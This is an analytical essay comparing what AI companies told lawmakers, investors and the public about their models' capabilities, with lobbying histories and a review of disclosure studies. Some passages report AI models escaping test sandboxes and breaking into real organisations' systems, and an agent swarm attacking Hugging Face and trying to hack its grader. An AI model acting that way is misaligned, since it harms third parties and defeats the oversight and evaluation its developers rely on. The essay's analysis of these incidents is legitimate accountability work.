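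Neither side had to admit a mistake. Anthropic strengthened safeguards it said had been adequate, and the government withdrew an order it had never explained in detail. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new classifier or the promises resolved the government's concern.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be before a government should act. A source told Axios that a shared scale might have prevented the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). Anthropic has since drafted such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could learn of it. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score close to zero on added ability. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the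 draft, which is sensible because a developer has a conflict of interest when it writes the scale for judging its own failures.

### Break-ins during testing

In July, reports emerged that AI models had attacked real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that they hacked another company. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

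Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had compromised real-world systems in some of them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names Mythos 5 and an internal research model among the models responsible. Claude Opus 4.7 was also involved. According to the article, the models gained access because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

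On August 4, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the company's own because AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, though the testers had switched off the hacking safeguards in both. SecurityWeek later reported another break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR.

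In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. This matches the safety reports, which involve Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model. Anthropic also reported the access as something that had happened, rather than warning that it "could" happen. The court rulings against Alphabet and Facebook encourage this kind of disclosure.

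But a count of models is less informative than a count of incidents. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's and AISI's reports, so the model count stays at four with or without AISI's case. An investor who sees only that count also can't tell that the safeguards were off, which makes the break-ins less alarming for customers. Nor can they tell that Anthropic overlooked one break-in for seven months, a more alarming fact for anyone relying on its monitoring.

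The Opus 4.6 break-in happened before Project Glasswing began, and Mythos 5's happened during testing before its release, so presumably before June 9. This means at least two of Anthropic's models had already attacked real systems in tests when the company defended its safety testing to the government in the June dispute. Anthropic based these statements on records that nobody had searched for such incidents. It didn't know about the attacks yet, so the statements were not dishonest.

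### OpenAI's position

OpenAI was working on similar abilities when Altman accused Anthropic of selling fear. Axios reported that by mid-May OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which outside testing suggested was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Companies and governments were asking for access to both. OpenAI also had its own programme for finding flaws, Daybreak. Epoch AI lists Daybreak and Glasswing as possible reasons for the jump in reported flaws. OpenAI's comparable effort suggests that Mythos Preview did deserve special caution.

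OpenAI's test results are hard to compare with AISI's. OpenAI's system cards report results on 15 simulated networks and count a network as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, whereas AISI averages the results of individual attempts. Extra attempts alone can raise a score a lot, as they did on SRE-Bench, so OpenAI's method gives a higher score for the same ability.

Altman's tone had changed by July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely after negotiating with the government. He told the business channel CNBC that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims", or the world would soon become uncomfortable. He called the negotiations very productive, while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman and his interviewer debated whether OpenAI had taken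 security seriously before an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it had already rated the model Critical in hacking and was selling a version that refuses to write working attacks, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. That release was broader than the April release of Mythos Preview, so Altman kept his word to that extent. The two companies' arrangements became more alike in October, when Anthropic replaced Glasswing's closed list with a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

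## What companies tell lawmakers

When a company writes to a lawmaker, it usually describes what its models can do and asks for something in the same document. It might claim that models could soon help people build biological weapons, and ask the government to license the most powerful models. A change in what a company asks for doesn't show that it has changed its account of the models, though critics often cite such changes when they call a company inconsistent. A company can still think its models are dangerous but stop supporting licences because a new government has taken office or a bill is badly written.

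### OpenAI from 2022 to 2026

In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper on the EU's draft AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and some legislators wanted to classify general-purpose models as high-risk. According to a June 2023 report in Time, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers could put it to risky uses. The version the European Parliament approved that month no longer treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

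This is the clearest case of OpenAI playing down a model to a regulator, but the claim was reasonable because GPT-3 could do little besides write fluent text.

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government needed rules for AI that could manipulate people or help them make bioweapons, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He asked for a new agency that would license powerful models and could revoke licences. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, praising Altman as "night and day compared to other CEOs". Altman was more modest about GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then selling, which he called a tool that was good at tasks but not at whole jobs.

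About a week later, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. The models had not changed in that week, but the AI Act already had a text, while nobody had yet drafted the rule he was proposing in Washington.

In 2024, OpenAI again had to respond to a specific bill. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, and would have let the state sue those whose negligence risked a catastrophe. In an August letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate these models because they affected national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that leaving California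 would not help companies avoid the bill because it covered any company doing business in the state. OpenAI never argued that the models were harmless, so its claim about their capabilities had not changed. But it had earlier asked for new rules, and now it wanted the federal government to make them instead of California.

In March 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI responded that computers had once taken about 20 years to beat people on a new benchmark and now took one or two. It asked for protection from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked for more energy supply, chip export rules that favoured American AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted material.

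Altman testified to the Senate again that May. He said it would be disastrous to require government approval before a company could release a model, although he had proposed a similar requirement two years earlier. Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance.

OpenAI was therefore describing more capable models while asking for weaker rules. If its requests had depended only on its view of the danger, it would have asked for stricter ones. OpenAI's stated reason was that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown America's lead to be narrow. But a new administration that disliked AI regulation had also taken office, and OpenAI had no test results suggesting that licences had become less necessary.

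In 2026 OpenAI again asked for compulsory rules. In September it called on governments to make companies track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, had complained in October that OpenAI's policy proposals were vague and that its real aim was to stop states from regulating.

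| Date and audience | OpenAI's capability claim | Its request | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022, EU officials | GPT-3 alone is not high-risk | Keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class | – |
| May 2023, US Senate | Stronger models could help people make bioweapons | Federal licences | Both |
| August 2024, California | Frontier models affect national security | Federal rules in place of SB 1047 | The request |
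| March to May 2025, White House and Senate | Models overtake people on new tests within two years | Voluntary cooperation and no state laws | Both: a stronger claim, a weaker request |
| June to November 2026, governments and the public | Recursive self-improvement is beginning | Compulsory tracking and limits on capability | Both, upwards |

### Did Anthropic oppose SB 1047?

Dario Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years, AI could supply the missing steps that would let many more people carry out large biological attacks. He asked for compulsory testing and auditing. When the three years ended in July 2026, it was still unclear whether his forecast was right. Anthropic had by then added safeguards as a precaution, but a laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive.

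In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, though many accounts of its lobbying describe it as an opponent of the bill. Lansing (2026), for instance, writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company "publicly opposed" it. Anthropic made the offer in one of two letters it sent about the bill. It wanted to stop the state from suing before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and to remove a planned new regulator. These were large changes, and some supporters of the bill saw them as an attempt to gut it.

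The legislature made many of the changes, and on August 21 Amodei wrote to the governor that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this and still had concerns. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill, but it didn't simply oppose it either. The ambiguity was useful to a company with investors who disliked the bill and staff who wanted it to pass, though someone who was unsure might have written the same letter.

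OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 carried the same date. The two companies had similar models but disagreed about the bill, so we can't infer what a company thinks of its models from its position on a bill. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter supporting the bill because the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, also backed the bill. The governor vetoed it in September.

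A month later, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, urging governments to act within 18 months. It cited SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems on which the best score had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. Companies lobbying lawmakers rarely give them a claim this easy to check, and most of what lawmakers hear is forecasts.

### A forecast that has come due

Anthropic made its boldest forecast in its March 2025 response to the same White House consultation. It expected "powerful AI" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of models for national security risks, and an extra 50 gigawatts of electricity for AI by 2027.

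Four days later, speaking to a foreign-policy audience in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Anthropic therefore told the White House and the public similar things in the same week. That counts against the idea that it invented the forecast to get chip controls, although a company that wanted the controls badly enough could have repeated the forecast everywhere.

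The coding prediction was too early, at least for Anthropic as a whole, where AI wrote more than 80% of production code in May 2026. The larger forecast is only now due, and it is hard to judge because *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's tests of research work support different conclusions. Amodei had already moved the date by June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expected powerful AI if progress continued for another year or two, which means mid-2027 at the earliest.

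Anthropic's requests to lawmakers were modest during this period. In a June 2025 newspaper article, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, arguing that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. But he asked lawmakers only to make companies publish their safety practices. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly requires such publication, because, it said, "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

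In the June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had asked only for transparency and export controls because that seemed to be all it could get. The company's requests in 2025 therefore reflected its view of what was politically achievable as well as its view of the danger, and a lawmaker who took them as a sign that the risk was small would have misread them.

The dispute over New York's RAISE Act was about the law, not models. In June 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the bill could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical breaches, endangering smaller companies. Bores answered that the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, and that courts rarely impose maximum fines for small violations. He was right about the threshold, since no small company spends that much, and Clark's warning was misleading. Anthropic welcomed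 the bill after the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

Anthropic has also paid to spread its claim. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to the political group Public First Action, and said it did so partly because models had advanced so quickly from simple chatbots to agents that complete complex tasks.

### The draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026)). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.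 AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

The word "imminent" matters more than the figure of 50 deaths, which caused much of the outrage but is similar to one that California and New York already use. A month earlier, Amodei had warned of an internet takeover that he thought might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was at least six months off, which is hardly imminent. The draft also covered releasing or using a model but not training one, so the government might have been unable to stop a company from building the system Amodei feared.

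*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today, and he reads it as a victory for Anthropic's business interests. Anthropic did have a business interest in the draft, because the June order against its models had given no specific reasons and the draft would have required strong ones. A company could also want that protection on principle, because a government that can ban models without explanation can misuse the power.

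An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying it contained the proposals the company had been promoting since June. A senior policy official then backed away from parts of it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei has since said that some congressional offices asked for the text, that his staff went beyond what he intended, and that he hadn't read it. If that is accurate, the September warning and the October draft differed at least partly because different people wrote them. But Anthropic's staff took the draft to Congress, so lawmakers had good reason to treat it as the company's position.

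### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

AI company employees raised the idea of pacing before executives did. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei adopted the phrase on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that graded them. His forecast about the internet assumes a swarm that is equally misaligned but more capable.

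He rejected the criticism that he should have backed a pause in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In this case, his claim about capabilities changed first, and his request changed as a result.

The essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei supported that step by saying of Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Companies'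 control over what they disclose is also the best argument against relying on their accounts of their models, including Amodei's.

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", but that a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to give the government power to block training or releases. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating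 a bill that would override state laws. The company changed its request after a public backlash, though its claim about capabilities was nearly the same.

| Date and audience | Anthropic's capability claim | Its request | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, US Senate | AI could enable biological attacks in two to three years | Compulsory testing and audits | – |
| July to August 2024, California | Much the same | Amend SB 1047, then cautious approval | The request, after the bill changed |
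| March to September 2025, White House and California | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Chip controls, government testing and transparency | Both: a stronger claim, a weaker request |
| September 2026, the public | AI is speeding up its own development | Embedded evaluators and coordinated limits | Both, upwards |
| October 2026, Congress | No new claim | High bar for blocking a release, some state laws overridden | The request, downwards |
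| November 2026, Congress and the public | AI is surpassing people in many fields | Power to block training, states free to go further | Mainly the request, upwards |

Anthropic also followed some of its own advice. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in capabilities research. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay reduced Anthropic's lead, it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but outsiders have to take the company's word for what it would otherwise have done.

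Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise absurdly small. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it can improve itself. Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods would then add 84 days in total. The voluntary wait is at most a quarter of the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. This difference fits Amodei's view that a company can't slow down much while its rivals don't, but it could also reflect a reluctance to slow down.

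### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google also responded to the March 2025 consultation, complaining that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Its response focused on energy, copyright, export rules and a single federal law in place of many state ones. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind researchers published their far more alarming paper on AGI safety.

The two documents are consistent, because one is about what policymakers should emphasise and the other is about what might go wrong. But convention can't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic answered the same questions from the White House and put its forecast at the centre. The two companies also had different commercial interests. Google sells cloud computing around the world and argued that export controls placed a heavy burden on American cloud companies, so dramatic claims about AI's power would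 have helped the case for controls it disliked. Anthropic mostly rents its computing and wanted the controls.

Google's tone had changed by late 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction of Amodei's September proposals, and on November 30 he endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, VandeHei and Allen report.

Microsoft's requests have followed a similar course to OpenAI's. Its president, Brad Smith, endorsed licences for powerful models when he testified to the Senate in September 2023. At the May 2025 hearing with Altman, he told senators that the race with China would depend mostly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. In December 2026, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". OpenAI, Microsoft and to a lesser extent Anthropic all asked for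 strong rules in 2023, weaker ones in 2025 and strong ones again in 2026. AI became more capable throughout, so their requests seem to have followed the political mood in Washington more closely than the models' capabilities, at least until this year.

Meta has come closest to using a low estimate of AI's capabilities as an argument against regulation. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, campaigned against SB 1047 and called the existential risk that motivates such laws an illusion. He appears to have been sincere, since he had told every audience for years that language models lack basic understanding.

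Meta's statements in July 2025 allow a closer comparison. On 18 July, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because the code created legal uncertainty and would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe. He was objecting to safety duties for the most capable models, but he offered regulators no view on how capable Meta's would soon be. Twelve days later, Mark Zuckerberg published his letter announcing that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

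### Trade associations

A trade association represents many members, most of which don't build frontier models. It probably makes weaker capability claims than its boldest member would, because every member has to accept the text.

The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked EU leaders in June 2025 to pause the AI Act. It argued that companies could not prepare for rules whose details were still missing, but gave no real account of what models could do. This seems evasive compared with Zuckerberg's letter, but Kaplan's statement, which Meta made to regulators in its own name, also left out capabilities. Whether a document describes capabilities may therefore depend more on its subject than on whether a company or its association wrote it.

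Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded another industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models, and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing for biological and hacking abilities, and its members have agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities. Some of the same companies therefore belong both to an association that says little about dangerous abilities and to the Forum, which writes almost entirely about them. These few examples can't show what is typical, but they don't support a general rule that associations play down models' abilities.

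### Do companies play ability up or down?

AI companies have played down their existing models to governments and played up future ones. OpenAI played down GPT-3 to European officials. In March 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI wanted electricity and export rules from the White House, they played up what AI would soon be able to do. At a 2023 hearing, Sam Altman described GPT-4 in modest terms but was alarming about its successors.

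How much a company stresses its models' abilities to lawmakers varies more with the subject than with which government it is addressing. Companies tend to stress ability when they want chips, electricity or a federal framework that they can help design. When a legislature has a specific bill that would bind them, they say less about ability and argue about costs, vague wording or rival jurisdictions. The difference is sometimes innocent, because a company asking for power stations has to explain what the electricity is for, but it can object to a clause without mentioning its models.

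Time reported in 2024 that AI companies whose leaders publicly called for regulation often favoured permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings with congressional offices. Few records of those meetings exist, so nobody can say whether the companies also described their models differently there.

Officials have also complained about omissions. Amodei met President Trump and other AI executives in late September 2026 but didn't mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on October 8 and published an account the next evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic answered that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once it finished its reviews. That would justify not giving a full account in September, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't have warned officials that a review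 was under way.

Lawmakers from both parties told Curi that AI executives switch between promises of prosperity and warnings of doom, sometimes in one appearance. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because a very capable technology could bring both. But lawmakers who hear both messages still don't know how likely either outcome is, and readers of Anthropic's prospectus had the same problem.

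### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he said it had a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In September 2026 he suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also described Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, arguing that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies with small custom models cannot.

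The economic reasoning is sound, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that complying costs any developer $5 million a year. That is about 0.03% of the $17.0 billion Anthropic earned in a single quarter of 2026, but half the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

In reply to the 2025 accusation, Amodei said that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its main duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that line, the same $5 million would be 1% of revenue. A threshold like this addresses most of Sacks's objection, so the strength of that objection depends largely on whether Congress would include one. Any exemption also has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note.

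In a passage of its prospectus that Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that the rules it advocates could raise its costs, delay its models or "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also warned that regulators might use its own disclosures to treat it more harshly than less open rivals. These warnings are compatible with what it told lawmakers, but they are weak evidence of its motives, because no company would tell the SEC that it wanted regulation to drive its competitors out of business.

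Sacks thinks Anthropic's proposals would burden the industry too much, while Hashim and Häggström think they would restrain Anthropic too little, and both could be right. A dominant company would do best under a law with high paperwork costs and little power to stop a release, because the costs would keep small rivals out and the company could go on as before. The October draft, which required registered evaluators but set a very high bar for government action, resembles such a law more than the November proposals do. In November, Amodei asked for waiting periods and a power to block training, which would hurt the leading developers most because they have the strongest models to hold back.

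That makes the November plan riskier for Anthropic to request if it doesn't mean it, but only if the plan has a chance of becoming law. VandeHei and Allen observe that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. A company risks little by requesting a strict rule that it expects lawmakers to refuse. Anthropic's support will face a harder test when a bill with those powers is moving through Congress, since OpenAI found it much easier in 2023 and 2024 to support regulation before there was a specific text.

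## What large-sample studies have measured

Most known cases of an AI company describing one model in two ways came to light because a journalist, critic or outside evaluator found them suspicious. Such cases can't show how common the practice is, or whether AI companies do it more than other companies. To find out, researchers would have to compare matched statements across a large sample chosen by a fixed rule. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest one covers a European consultation held before ChatGPT existed.

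### Survey answers and submissions in the EU

In 2020 and 2021, the European Commission consulted the public on the plans that became the AI Act. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina collected 857 submissions, of which 348 contained both survey answers and a text in the participant's own words. Survey participants rated their concern about safety, their concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI, each from 0 to 5. The researchers had a language model score the texts on the same three subjects.

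They then converted both sets of scores to a common scale, on which the average participant scores zero and one unit is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. They subtracted each participant's survey score from its text score. The 38 business associations had an average gap of +1.00, so they expressed more concern in their texts than in their survey answers, relative to other participants. The 15 public authorities had an average gap of −0.70. Academics and NGOs had small negative gaps that could be due to chance.

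This result is only weak evidence against the idea that businesses play down AI's dangers to regulators, because the two scores barely measure the same thing. Their correlation was 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean no such relationship. How worried a participant sounded about safety in its text therefore predicted almost nothing about its survey answer.

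The language model gave nearly identical scores in five runs, so random error doesn't explain the mismatch. The researchers had asked it whether each text discussed safety risks, while the survey asked participants how concerned they were. When they told the model to predict the survey answers instead, the correlations were still only 0.046 to 0.163. A business association that employs professionals to write long position papers may mention every risk and so get a high score, even if its members aren't very worried about any of them. The researchers accept that such differences in genre and expertise could produce the pattern, and they don't treat the pattern as evidence of strategy.

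The study also compares two formats more than two audiences. Participants sent both their survey answers and their texts to the Commission, and the researchers downloaded both from its public website, although they regard the survey as the more private of the two. They did not measure capability claims, and a trade group can be very worried about biased hiring software without thinking the software is capable.

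### AI in company reports

Annual reports provide a much larger sample, and companies describe their business in one section and their risks in another, so the two can be compared within each report. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* covers more than 30,000 reports from over 7,000 US companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, while the share that mentioned it in describing their business doubled from 12% to nearly 25%. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, and 7% did the reverse.

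Securities law could produce this imbalance by itself, because an extra warning may protect a company from lawsuits and AI washing invites them.

The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 of the companies. The ten largest technology firms, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, wrote an average of 17 sentences each about legal risks and eight about risks to society. They tended to attribute the risks to society to misuse by others and rarely to their own systems. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities. Many of the sentences were generic, but the researchers didn't measure how many.

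*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) came closer to measuring vagueness, using filings by companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI rose from 29 to 185 per 100 filings. Passages about AI the company was already using rose from about 8 to 25 per 100 filings, but their share of the total fell from 26% to 13%. General or unclear passages accounted for most of the growth. The share describing plans stayed at 6% to 7%, though it would presumably have risen if companies were trying to excite investors with promises.

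Companies may still benefit, at least for a while, from overstating their AI to investors who can't check. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compared what listed companies in China said about AI with what they invested in it. Shares in the companies that exaggerated most did unusually well in the three to six months after disclosure. Long-term institutional investors could identify these companies, partly by visiting them, and reduced their holdings. However, few of the companies in such a sample are likely to build frontier models.

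In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gathered 539 documents, including annual reports, sustainability reports and AI policies, for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Human reviewers, assisted by a language model, decided whether each company had acknowledged each of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. The paper also reported separate results for developers of general-purpose AI.

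The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among those 100, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks each. Eleven acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None acknowledged the danger of companies racing to release AI at the expense of safety, which a panel of 272 experts had rated among the most severe risks.

The low figure for misalignment shows that the subject seldom appears in documents written for shareholders and the general public. It doesn't show that developers hide the subject, because the researchers excluded model cards and technical documentation, where developers are most likely to discuss it. Checking the same 13 developers' model cards for the same 24 risks would allow a comparison between audiences. That comparison would still omit OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was listed on a stock exchange when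 the researchers drew their sample in December 2025.

### Promises and conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, one of which was to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73% and Meta 67%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. xAI had not signed the commitments.

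All 16 companies earned the point for reporting capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. At least three, including OpenAI, did not earn the point for reporting limitations. This is weak evidence that companies are more willing to publish their models' strengths than their weaknesses.

The scores measure what companies published about their conduct, which may differ from the conduct itself. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a company could guard its weights well without publishing the details. Companies whose models produced no images or sound got full marks for labelling such content as AI-generated, even though they had none to label.

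The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, published a newer set of grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers.

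The institute's expert assessment concluded that leaders' "reassuring public messaging" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from how the companies did business and what they wanted from legislators. The experts chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far they agreed. A company that sincerely thinks the danger is small can also reassure the public and oppose a bill without contradicting itself.

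Scoring may affect what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* placed five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the middle of its ranking. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

### One developer compared with itself

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) compares what a single company, OpenAI, wrote for the general public with what it wrote for researchers, up to July 2025. The word "ethics" or a variant of it appeared in 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%).

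The audience may explain this difference, but so may document length. A research paper is usually much longer than a web article, so it is more likely to contain any given word. Most of the publications that used the word did so three times or fewer. The sample used by Wilfley and colleagues included no documents written for investors. They studied vocabulary, and a company could use quite different words for two audiences while making the same claim about its model to both.

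### Designing the missing study

A better study would begin with a list of models, such as every main model that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have released since January 2025. For each one, researchers would collect everything the company published about it within 90 days of release, including launch announcements, system cards, earnings calls, prospectuses, testimony and letters to governments. They would fix the search rule before reading anything, so that the sample didn't favor striking quotations. Claims about "our systems" or AI in general would go into a separate group, because nobody can tell which model they describe.

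Investor documents would be the scarcest, since only Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have reported to shareholders throughout that period.

Coders would then record which ability each claim concerns and how strong the claim is. For AI research, they could use a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: the model gives no useful help.
- 1: it helps with parts of a task.
- 2: it completes most well-defined tasks under supervision.
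- 3: it completes them alone.
- 4: it does an expert's whole job, including choosing what to work on.

Many claims set only a minimum or maximum, so coders should record the full range of levels a claim allows. OpenAI's two statements about GPT-5.3-Codex show why.

| What coders record | Launch announcement: "instrumental in creating itself" | System card: not High in self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
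| Ability | AI research | AI research |
| Levels the claim allows | 1 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Certainty | Stated as fact | The company's judgement |
| Time frame | Present | Present |
| Conditions | Staff used it for debugging, deployment and tests | Compared with a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |

The two ranges overlap, but their midpoints are 2.5 and 1. The gap of 1.5 roughly measures the difference in emphasis. Ranges that didn't overlap would indicate a contradiction.

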